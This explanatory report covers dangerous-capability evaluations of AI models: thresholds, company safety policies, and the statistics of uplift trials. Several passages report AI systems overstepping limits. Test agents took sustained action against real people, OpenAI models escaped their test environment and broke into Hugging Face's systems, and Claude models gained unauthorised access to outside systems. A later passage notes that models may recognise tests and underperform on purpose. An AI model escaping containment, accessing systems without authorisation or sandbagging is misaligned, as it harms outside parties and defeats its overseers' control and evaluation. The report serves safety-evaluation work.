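# Measuring the money, skill, time and compute needed to cause harm with AI

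## Capability tests and what an attacker needs

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether, or how well, an AI model can do something that could enable serious harm. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and some governments run their own. Most of the tests cover hacking or biological and chemical weapons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries, describes capability evaluations as "almost ubiquitous", though of greatly varying rigour. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

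Developers use the results of capability tests to decide how to release a model. Many have published safety policies based on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes these policies as if-then commitments, such as tightening security and monitoring use in real time if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use a weapon of mass destruction.

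Such a test gives a good deal of information about the model but much less about the people who might misuse it. Similarly, a test of whether anyone can open a safe would give the same result for nearly every safe, because someone can. A shopkeeper deciding where to keep the day's takings needs to know who could open the safe, with what tools, how quickly and at what cost. A safe that only a master locksmith can open, in an afternoon, protects the money well enough, but one that any passer-by can open in two minutes with a screwdriver offers almost no protection.

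### How evaluators test models

The cheapest evaluations are sets of questions with known answers. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on biology research. Virologists with doctorates wrote the 322 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test to measure practical knowledge of laboratory work. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) writes that such tests are broad and reproducible but model the back-and-forth of real misuse poorly.

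An agent task gives the model tools, such as a command line, and a goal that takes many steps to reach. Hacking tests often take this form. The evaluator may ask for an exploit, which is working code that uses a software flaw to do something the software's owner has not allowed, or may have the model attack a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attacks safely. Evaluators record the success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. They also cap each attempt with a token budget, the maximum amount of text the model may process, counted in word fragments called tokens. Some report a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, grades its cyber tasks by the experience a human would need to do them. AISI's *Frontier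 AI Trends Report* says that models were completing apprentice-level tasks (under a year of experience) in 2023 and had begun to complete expert-level tasks (typically ten years or more) in 2025. These grades don't measure how much skill a person needs to operate the model.

In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and try to get harmful help from the model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that these exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so they don't show whether a user could have acted on it.

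Trials with people measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with other available tools. Researchers give two groups the same task and let only one group use the model. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. What people can do without the model is the baseline, and a fair baseline includes search engines and manuals, because otherwise the measured uplift would include help that a library could have supplied. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition in which the model works alone, to show whether the person contributes anything or only passes on the model's answer. Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for the harmful one.

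Developers often combine these methods. Anthropic used automated tests, expert red-teaming and uplift trials in its biological assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview.

### What a pass shows

When a model completes a task, the evaluator knows that it can do at least that much. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound and argue that no evaluation can supply the matching upper bound. Their best example comes from a hacking benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a common class of memory flaw. The Naptime project then gave the same model better tools and procedures, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The improvement came from the work that skilled people put in around the model. A novice would not have known how to do that work, so the 5% score can be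 accurate for a novice even if the 100% score is accurate for an expert.

A high test score supports a narrower claim than readers tend to draw from it. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) compares evaluations to laboratory experiments, whose results hold under the conditions of the experiment. A model's ability to spot errors that researchers planted in published laboratory protocols does not show that it can help someone rescue a failed experiment. The two abilities may overlap, but the second needs its own evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general problem an "evaluation gap" and cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers to real users.

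Test conditions also differ from an attacker's. An evaluator supplies a working environment, suitable tools and someone who can recognise a success, all of which a criminal would have to find. The test also runs without interruption or the risk of being caught. But a determined attacker may have more than the evaluator allowed, such as months to keep trying. A test can therefore overstate or understate the danger, and a pass alone doesn't show which.

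Making a test more realistic can also make it more dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which AISI gave its agents internet access to mirror an attacker's tools. Some of the agents took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls.

### Money, expertise, time and compute

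Four resources describe most of what an attacker has to spend. Money buys tools, materials, other people's labour and access to models.

Expertise includes knowledge of the subject and skill at using an AI model. Zhang lists these separately, which is sensible because a good biologist may not program well. Part of expertise is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to learn from written instructions, such as how a safe's dial feels as a safecracker turns it.

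Time means hours of work, and also the weeks or months an attacker can keep going before running out of money, nerve or luck.

Compute is the processing power that runs or modifies a model. An attacker can rent it, so it is partly a matter of money. It is listed separately because evaluators set it themselves when they choose a token budget or a number of attempts, and in doing so they make an unstated assumption about the attacker. Suppose a model opens the safe on 2% of independent attempts. The chance of at least one success is about 10% in five attempts and about 87% in a hundred. Zhang asks which number of attempts better matches the time and money a real attacker can sustain. A hundred may be reasonable if the attacker can rehearse in private, but even five is generous if every failure sets off an alarm.

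To some extent, these resources can substitute for one another. A thief who cannot open a safe can pay a locksmith or, without the money for that, spend a weekend on what the locksmith would finish in ten minutes. Substitution has limits, though, because someone still has to be in the room with a drill while the owner is out. A barrier is anything an attacker lacks and must obtain, such as knowledge, materials, access or money. AI models lower some barriers but not others. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay by Carter Musheno for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives several examples. A model can write propaganda in bulk, but the attacker still needs an audience that trusts the writer. It can also explain uranium enrichment, but it cannot supply the centrifuges.

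Developers already reason about barriers to some degree. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a "bottleneck assessment", in which experts name a barrier that they believe holds attackers back, such as laboratory skill, and evaluators test whether the model would remove it. If it would not, the developer can treat the risk as low, but that inference depends on the experts having picked the right barrier.

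### Two kinds of threshold

An actor threshold is the least money, skill, time and compute with which a given kind of attacker can cause a given harm. For a locked safe, a capability threshold might be that the model can work out how to open the lock, while an actor threshold might be that an untrained burglar with the model can open it in an hour for $200. The same burglar might also be able to open it in ten minutes for $2,000, so an actor threshold is usually a set of sufficient combinations, in which no resource can be reduced without adding more of another, rather than a single number.

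The two thresholds can move independently. A model may cross a capability threshold without changing any actor threshold, if the lack of that capability never held attackers back. An actor threshold may also fall with no new capability, because the model became cheaper to run or someone built an easier interface. Company policies mix the two ideas. Among the twelve developers whose policies Zhang compared, the coding company Magic specified an attacker's education, time in months and compute budget, while others left the attacker implicit.

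### Ladders and gates

CSIS uses the image of a gate and a ladder to consider attackers and models together. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the ladder is the resources the actor can use to reach it. Every actor already has some rungs, and AI can add more. The gate's height represents only how difficult the harm is to cause, not how severe it would be.

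A novice may gain a lot of capability from a model because they start with little, while a trained expert already knows most of what it could teach and gains mostly speed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of biological risks, finds that people acting alone gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, and are still limited by their expertise and their ability to carry out the physical work.

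A criminal group trying to open a safe can pool skills and equipment, which helps it act on information. It may lack only one thing, perhaps a member who understands electronic locks, and a model that fills that gap enables the whole group to succeed. A state could probably open the safe already, so its relative gain is small. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that a modest improvement may matter more in absolute terms when the user has specialists, private data and automated laboratories. A state might benefit from being able to open ten thousand safes in a night, even if opening one faster is of little use to it. An insider who knows the combination hardly needs a model.

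The person who learns the most from a model isn't necessarily the one who becomes dangerous. If causing harm takes ten steps, a novice who goes from completing two of them to completing eight still can't cause it, while a group that goes from nine to ten can. An average over all users would hide this difference, so uplift should be reported separately for each group, as the review recommends. Some developers now assess uplift for particular groups. Anthropic, for example, concluded that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help "well-resourced threat actors".

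The ladder comparison treats barriers as interchangeable, but often they are not, since no amount of extra knowledge makes up for missing uranium. It also assumes that the climber is human. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. CSIS interprets the incident as models climbing much of the cyber ladder by themselves. If so, attackers may eventually need almost no expertise for some hacking, leaving compute and money as the resources to measure. However, those models relied on OpenAI's own hardware and staff, so the incident does not show how much an outsider would have had to pay.

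### Four views and four questions

Researchers hold four main views on what an evaluation should measure:

- Evaluators should establish whether a dangerous capability exists at all, because safeguards have to be ready before anyone knows which attackers will turn up.
- Evaluators should measure what people can do with a model, often as a ratio of performance with it to performance without it, because harm depends on the person and the model together.
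- Evaluators should measure the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, because an attack that is possible but ruinously expensive threatens few people.
- Evaluators should estimate expected harm, the number of attempts times the chance that one succeeds times the damage from a success, for graded types of attacker and with and without AI, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out to do.

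Four questions of fact divide them:

- Do test scores predict what novices achieve in biology?
- How much does a result change when the evaluator spends more on the test?
- What do attacks cost, and how fast are those costs falling?
- When attacks get cheaper, do more people attempt them?

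## The case for testing whether a capability exists

The simplest of the four views is that an evaluator should first test whether a model can do something dangerous, and consider the money and skill required only if it can. The evaluator picks a task that an attacker would have to complete, gives the model good tools and many attempts, and records whether it ever succeeds. If it does, the developer applies stronger safeguards, regardless of who the attackers might be.

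### Why a yes or no can be enough

Testing whether a capability exists is appealing largely because a negative result can make it unnecessary to estimate how much money, skill and time an attack would take with the model's help. If the attack requires some ability, and an evaluator with more of these resources than any plausible attacker can't get the model to show it, then attackers won't manage it either. Evaluators call this ruling out a capability. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on it. The framework defines its main capability thresholds as the minimal set of abilities that a model must have to cause severe harm along the paths Google's staff have foreseen, and Google accepts the risk of any model that reaches none of its thresholds.

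A developer who has to rule a capability out must also act when the evidence is unclear. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking capability, the top level in its policy. It had placed earlier models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. In biology, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier treated GPT-5 as past its lower threshold while saying it had no definitive evidence, and that Anthropic had done much the same with Claude Opus 4. In practice, then, these developers apply safeguards unless the capability is clearly absent.

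A yes-or-no result also takes little work to produce and is easy to check, at least in hacking. A computer can record whether a model reached the end of a cyber range, and a second evaluator can repeat the run. People can dispute much more in a cost estimate, such as what an attacker's time is worth. Anterola and colleagues think easy checking matters because companies now set their own thresholds and often use private tests, so outsiders can't verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company can then set a weak threshold while claiming commitments like its competitors', which pressures them to weaken theirs.

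Costs go out of date, too. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, it cut the price and made the model up to 30% faster, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An attack that was too expensive in September might have been affordable by the end of the year. A developer can respond by tightening safeguards if it runs the model on its own servers, but it can't take back the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, once it has published them. The decision to publish therefore has to remain sound at every later price, and a test of what the model can do is more useful for that decision than an estimate of today's costs.

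Some harms involve no attacker whose money, skill, time and compute could be measured. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic then searched its own test records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. No criminal used these models or paid for their computing, so an actor threshold would not have applied. It would have been more useful to know beforehand that the models could gain this kind of access.

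Company policies already include thresholds for such cases. Google has one for when it can no longer rule out a model "significantly undermining human control", and Anthropic has one for AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting consequences, whether or not anyone intended it.

### What the companies' thresholds require

For deliberate misuse, the policies are based on more than capability, despite their name. This comparison uses version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), version 3.1 of Google's framework (April 2026), and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026).

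| Threshold | What an evaluator must show | Attacker named | Baseline named |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hacking, High | Capability: the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking by automating it | None | None |
| OpenAI, hacking, Critical | Capability: the model attacks well-defended systems without human help | None | None |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Uplift: meaningful help in creating a known threat | Novices | Tools available in 2021 |
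| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Uplift for an expert creating a new threat, or capability to do the full technical work alone | An expert, or none | None |
| Google, hacking | Uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale | None | No generative AI |
| Google, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI |
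| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | Uplift: significant help | People with basic technical backgrounds | None |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | Uplift: the model substitutes for scarce experts | A well-resourced team | The best AI models of 2023 |

Only OpenAI's hacking thresholds depend purely on what a model can do. Anterola and colleagues classify them as capability-based and Google's hacking threshold as outcome-based. They point out that a model could meet OpenAI's High level without meeting Google's threshold if it could automate attacks but did not add enough harm. Anthropic has no hacking threshold, though it still tests for hacking ability and applies safeguards against misuse. An earlier version of its policy described a threshold without settling the exact level, and a rewrite in February 2026 dropped the category.

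The lower biology thresholds are more alike, since all three companies describe help for people with limited skill or resources. In November 2025, Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold, although OpenAI and Anthropic were already treating their own leading models as past theirs. An outsider can't tell from the thresholds' wording whether the models differed or the companies set their thresholds at different levels.

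A threshold based on whether a model helps is hard to apply without a baseline, because almost any model helps somebody compared with nothing. Anthropic had this problem with its threshold for novel weapons, which used to require only that a model "significantly help" threat actors. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that many existing models already met this threshold on a literal reading, and that this reading did not match the risk it had in mind. Anthropic's public history of the policy (2026) records a revision the following month.

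The current wording describes a team that could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic's example is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. The baseline for comparison is, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This is close to an actor threshold because it includes a budget, a staff and a baseline, although it doesn't limit the team's time.

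All the baselines in the table are fixed in the past. This stops companies from excusing each new model by pointing to the last one, although Google does consider rival models later, when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But over time a fixed baseline falls further behind what attackers can already use, and measuring improvement over the tools of 2021 becomes much the same as measuring what the model can do.

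The thresholds for automating AI research include costs. Anthropic would count a model as able to replace its researchers only if it did so at "competitive costs" (within a factor of five), and Google's equivalent requires roughly comparable costs. No misuse threshold has such a limit. The companies evidently accept that an ability matters less if nobody can afford to use it, at least for work they would pay for themselves.

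### Two biology thresholds in autumn 2026

Anthropic calls its threshold for known weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel weapons CB-2. It released three leading models in ten weeks that autumn and found that none reached CB-2.

In its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, Anthropic classified Mythos 5.1 as CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks later, it classified Claude Opus 5.5 the same way in that model's *System Card* (2026). Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the biology tests and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying, which limited its ability to stand in for scarce experts. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had applied to earlier models.

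The evidence on Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, came partly from an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work on a research scenario with the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In each of two scenarios, at least 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without it. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

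Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic hasn't explained what higher number would have changed it. That is a serious problem for anyone who values this kind of test for being hard to dispute. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. The answer is yes or no, but people reach it by weighing graded evidence, some of which, such as the working days saved, already measures what an attacker would need.

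MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision, noted that it depended heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the group knew of dated from May. The lower threshold was much easier to apply, because Anthropic could treat a model as having crossed it and add the safeguards without proving anything.

### A floor at the first success

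Anterola and colleagues propose a hacking threshold that leaves far less to judgement. It uses a cyber range called TLO, on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Developers would have to apply stronger safeguards once a model completed the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. Before testing, evaluators would fix the number of attempts, the software through which the model acts, and a budget of 100 million tokens. The budget has to be part of the rule because models complete more of the attack when they can use more tokens.

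The alternative would be a percentage threshold, such as a success rate above 5%. Anterola and colleagues reject it because someone would have to defend 5% against people who preferred 2% or 10%, whereas the difference between never and sometimes is hard to dispute. That difference also corresponds to a real change, since no model completed the attack before 2026. The first two to do so were GPT-5.5, which succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10. OpenAI and AISI had, independently of each other, identified a meaningful level of capability at about that point.

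To decide what counts as distinguishable from zero, the proposal uses an exact confidence interval, known as the Clopper–Pearson interval. It contains the true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The lower end is the rate at which a model would do at least this well only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which it would do this badly or worse only 2.5% of the time. The floor applies when the lower end is above zero. For ten attempts, the intervals are wide:

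| Successes in 10 | 95% interval for the true success rate | Floor reached? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% | No |
| 1 | 0.3% to 45% | Yes |
| 2 | 3% to 56% | Yes |
| 6 | 26% to 88% | Yes |

Two successes in ten attempts therefore show that a model can complete the attack, but give little information about how often it would succeed. At a true success rate of 3%, an attacker would need about 33 attempts per success on average, and at 56% fewer than two. This difference greatly affects what an attack would cost, but it doesn't affect the floor, which requires only that the rate is above zero.

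A single success is enough to put the lower end above zero, so the rule amounts to "at least one success", and whether a model meets it depends partly on the number of attempts. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it succeeds at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A model has an even chance of succeeding at least once when *p* is about 7% with ten attempts, or about 0.7% with a hundred. Choosing the number of attempts therefore amounts to choosing a percentage, which brings back the argument the authors hoped to avoid. They are right to insist that evaluators fix the number in advance, but they don't propose one.

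The best practical argument for the floor comes from April 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for hacking, introduced safeguards and started a programme of restricted access. Mythos Preview did better on the same range, but Anthropic's policy had no hacking threshold. Under the proposed floor, both models would have triggered stronger safeguards. An outside evaluator could run the test now, though no authority could enforce the result. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, for example, penalises a developer for breaking its own safety framework but not for missing an industry-wide standard.

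Anterola and colleagues could not specify a similar floor for biology. They found no test that covers the whole path to a weapon, that outsiders have validated and that current models haven't mastered. Evaluators can let a model attack a fake company from start to finish, but in biology they can test only pieces of the task. A positive result on one piece does not show that anyone could do the rest.

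### What failures and passes leave open

Zero successes in a test are weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than they appear. A model with a true success rate of 20% will fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time. An evaluator needs 59 straight failures to rule out a 5% success rate with 95% confidence. These calculations account only for chance and assume that attackers will work under the evaluator's conditions. GPT-4 Turbo's improvement in the Naptime project shows how wrong that assumption can be.

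Developers have made this kind of mistake themselves. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers, although it thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. Anterola and colleagues add that a model may recognise a test and perform below its ability.

One reply is to make the tests less likely to miss a capability. Google tries to test its models with the tools and computing power that outsiders are likely to add later. But it concedes that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities. This weakens the case for ruling out a capability, because an evaluator can do so only if it tried harder to find the capability than an attacker could. A company can reasonably claim that about a lone novice, but much less believably about a state, or about thousands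 of hackers working on published weights for years. So even a test that is meant to ignore attackers depends on a rough estimate of their resources.

A safety margin offers some protection against this. Google sets alert thresholds below its main ones, so that a warning comes before a model can reach a dangerous level between two assessments. But it is hard to know how wide a margin needs to be, especially when models are improving quickly, which is when developers need one most. Anthropic's original policy called for a buffer large enough to cover a sixfold scale-up, but after a year the company reported that its techniques couldn't predict such buffers with confidence and that it had relied on rough estimates. In February 2026 it said that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

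A pass has a different weakness in that it doesn't rank the models that achieve it. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have reached the proposed floor, although one succeeded three times as often as the other. Even that gap is uncertain, because the two intervals overlap and, by Fisher's exact test (a standard method for small samples), two equally capable models would show a gap at least this large about 17% of the time. The floor will also become less informative as models improve, because eventually every leading model will pass.

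The usual answer is to use several levels. OpenAI has High and Critical levels, and in April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Anterola and colleagues intend their floor as the lowest level in a series. The middle level is finding unknown software flaws, and the highest is breaking into well-defended systems without human help. They judge that AI has already reached the middle level for open-source software, citing a project that reported 203 confirmed new flaws, but has not reached the highest. More levels give a finer ranking, but each needs its own test, and these tests don't always exist. For example, OpenAI has not yet published an evaluation for its Critical level in biology.

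Supporters of the yes-or-no test can accept these limits and still argue that it should come first. Evaluators would run it on every model and pay for trials with people, or for careful cost estimates, only when a model passed. In hacking this is a sensible way to save money, as long as the first test gives models enough of a chance that failing it is good evidence they lack the capability. In biology it now saves much less, because OpenAI and Anthropic already treat their leading models as past the lower threshold. A test for that capability no longer screens those models out, and the remaining question is how much they help particular people.

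## The case for measuring what people can do with a model

To find out how much a model helps particular people, an evaluator has to watch people use it. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety testing should centre on such studies, because harm comes from a person working with a model. In most current tests that involve people, experts rate whether an answer is accurate or dangerous, but nobody tries to use it. An answer rated dangerous may be useless to someone who can't tell why a step failed, and a patient user may complete a hard task with a series of answers that each looked harmless.

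*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the American standards agency NIST, adds a practical reason to test the person and the model together. Evaluators often can't divide a task cleanly between the two, so they can't test each part separately and combine the results.

### Three conditions and two ratios

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing the same task under at least three conditions. In the first, people work alone with ordinary tools such as a search engine and manuals. In the second, the model works alone. In the third, people work with the model through the interface that real users would have. Teams can replace individuals.

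Comparing people who have the model with people who don't gives the uplift ratio:

U = (performance with AI) / (performance without AI)

A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference, and a ratio below 1 means that people did worse with it. The model-alone condition allows another comparison, the synergy ratio:

S = (performance with AI) / (the better of person alone and model alone)

If S is above 1, the person and the model achieve more together than either does separately. Some invented success rates show why both ratios are useful:

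| Person alone | Model alone | Person with model | U | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 30% | 3 | 3 |
| 10% | 60% | 60% | 6 | 1 |
| 10% | 60% | 45% | 4.5 | 0.75 |

If the model succeeds 5% of the time alone and 30% with a person, testing the model alone would miss most of the danger. If it succeeds 60% of the time with or without a person, the person may only be passing on the model's work, and a cheap automated test would have given the same result as an expensive trial. If adding a person lowers the success rate from 60% to 45%, an attacker would do better to leave the whole task to the model, and U understates what that attacker could achieve.

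Trials with people add the least information about the parts of hacking that agents can do by themselves, and the most about physical work, since a model alone can write laboratory instructions but can't carry them out.

### Why the ratio needs the rates beside it

Suppose a model raises people's success rate from 5% to 10% on one task and from 40% to 80% on another. U is 2 in both cases, but among a thousand people who try, the first change adds 50 successes (5 percentage points) and the second adds 400 (40 percentage points). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly points out that the same percentage rise in deaths means far more additional deaths if the cause is heart attacks than if it is shark attacks.

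The ratio also has a maximum, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. If 40% of people succeed unaided, U can't exceed 2.5. Vaccaro and colleagues give U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety evaluator, and they suggest that regulators could require a review when the ratio passes a set value. With a cut-off of 5, a task that more than a fifth of people can already do would never trigger a review, even if the model let everyone do it.

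Percentage points can mislead too. A rise from 0.1% to 5.1% and a rise from 40% to 45% both add 5 points, but the first multiplies the number of capable people by 51. The simplest remedy is to publish both success rates, so that readers can work out the difference or the ratio.

Vaccaro and colleagues like the ratio, U, partly because it has no units, which they say allows comparisons between studies that measure different things. That works for success rates and speed, but not for most rating scales. If experts grade plans from 0 to 10 and the average rises from 2 to 4, U is 2. If they number the same scale from 1 to 11, the average rises from 3 to 5 and U is 1.67. This is a problem for past work because only one of the nine public studies that Vaccaro and colleagues review used task completion as its measure. The others relied mainly on scores and ratings.

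When nobody succeeds without the model, calculating U means dividing by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as infinite and as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. This makes sense if the true unaided rate is zero, because the model has then made people a threat who weren't one before. But a trial can show only that nobody in a limited group succeeded. If 0 of 20 people succeed unaided, the 95% interval for the true rate runs up to 17%. A single success among 20 people with the model would then make U infinite, although the two groups differ by only one success. U is also infinite whether the success rate rises from zero to 1% or from zero to 90%, which is another reason to report the difference in percentage points.

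### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift trials to have 95% power for the smallest effect that matters for safety, with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. They argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm, the reverse of the usual priority in behavioural science.

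The number of people a trial needs depends heavily on the success rates. By the standard approximation, detecting a rise from 40% to 80% takes about 33 people per group, but detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 715. Few trials are that large. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies in biology, cybersecurity and other fields, and the median study had 110 participants. With two equal groups, a study of that size would detect the rise from 5% to 10% only about one time in six.

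Small trials often find "no significant difference", which means only that the data could plausibly have arisen by chance if the model had no effect. It doesn't show that the model had none. In one of Anthropic's trials, people who planned with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high as those without it, and that result was not significant.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before the trial, the evaluator chooses a margin, which is the largest effect that would be too small to matter. The evaluator then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out an increase larger than the margin and one to rule out a decrease that large. The evaluator can conclude that the effect is negligible only if both tests succeed. In practice, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

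Suppose 10 of 50 people succeed without the model and 14 of 50 succeed with it. The difference of 8 percentage points is not significant, and its 90% interval runs from about −6 to 22 points, so the trial is compatible with both no effect and a doubling of the success rate. If the evaluator treats a difference of less than 10 points as harmless, this trial can't show that the model is harmless. Even if the model made no difference, a trial would need about 416 people in each group to have a 95% chance of showing that any difference is within that margin. Showing that a model is safe can therefore take many more participants than showing that it is dangerous.

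Researchers disagree about how strict the standard should be for reporting an effect in a trial. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons, so a study with 20 comparisons allows each a rate of 0.25% instead of 5%. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this can hide real risks. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) used the correction in a study for Amazon, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They had 527 people with little or no relevant training write attack plans, which nobody carried out. Some had only a search engine and others had the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. To count as material, an improvement had to remain statistically significant after the correction, be at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appear both when people planned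 with the model from the start and when they used it to revise an earlier plan.

Each of these requirements makes false alarms less likely but also makes it easier to miss a real effect. If a study had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect in each of two independent comparisons, it would have only a 64% chance of detecting the effect in both. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also recommends a strict false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new causal claims. A trial designed to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect with a 5% false-alarm rate would have about a 79% chance with a 0.5% rate.

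A strict standard of proof is appropriate for a finding that other researchers will build on. It is less appropriate for a release decision, because a false alarm leads to unnecessary safeguards, while a missed effect may lead to a dangerous model being released to the public. Publishing the size of the effect with its uncertainty interval serves both purposes, since a regulator can then act on a worrying estimate before the evidence is strong enough for scientists to accept it.

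### Safe stand-ins for harmful tasks

The conclusions a trial can support also depend on the proxy task, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute lists several kinds. If the proxy is one necessary step of the harmful task, failure is strong evidence that people would fail at the whole task, but success is little evidence that they could complete the remaining steps. If the proxy is simply an easier task, failure is also reassuring, but success is hardly informative. A harmless task meant to need the same abilities as the harmful one is informative whether people succeed or fail, but only if the abilities really are the same.

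Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to check this. Experts would rate each task on features such as its complexity, the knowledge and tools it needs, and how easily others could detect it. A formula would turn the ratings for any two tasks into a similarity score. Researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks to see how well uplift on one predicts uplift on the other, and how quickly the predictions worsen as the tasks become less similar. They could trust a proxy for tasks within the range of similarity where the predictions had been accurate.

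The proposed standard for predicting uplift "well" is low and not quite settled. In their main text, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a proxy should account for more than 25% of the variation in uplift on tasks outside the data used to fit the prediction, which means a correlation above 0.5. In their appendix, they require a correlation of only 0.25, or about 6% of the variation. They also work through a biosecurity example there in which a proxy has an 88% chance of being valid, but the numbers behind it are assumptions. With the same numbers, two tasks with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance of forming a valid pair.

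Researchers can collect data only on safe tasks. They can show that uplift on one harmless task predicts uplift on another, but they rely on experts' ratings of similarity to extend that result to a weapon. A harmless task used as a proxy also covers only one route to the harm. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on routes that nobody studied.

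### Forecasting uplift between trials

New models appear faster than researchers can run trials, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would take the models that have been through trials and fit an equation of the form

U = β₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + β₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + …

where each β is the change in uplift that goes with a one-point change in that score. For a minor new version, a developer would run the benchmarks and calculate U. It would run a new trial as a spot check, or when the forecast passed a set level.

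The equation needs many comparable trials, and few exist. The nine studies in the review used different tasks and measures, and four did not report how many people took part. With so little data, an equation that uses several benchmarks could fit almost perfectly and still predict badly. The equation also can't handle an infinite U, so it would fail for the new capabilities that Vaccaro and colleagues consider most serious. Forecasting success rates with and without the model would avoid that problem. Even then, forecasts are least reliable for models that score far above those in past trials, and these are the models for which developers most need forecasts.

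### Which tools count as ordinary

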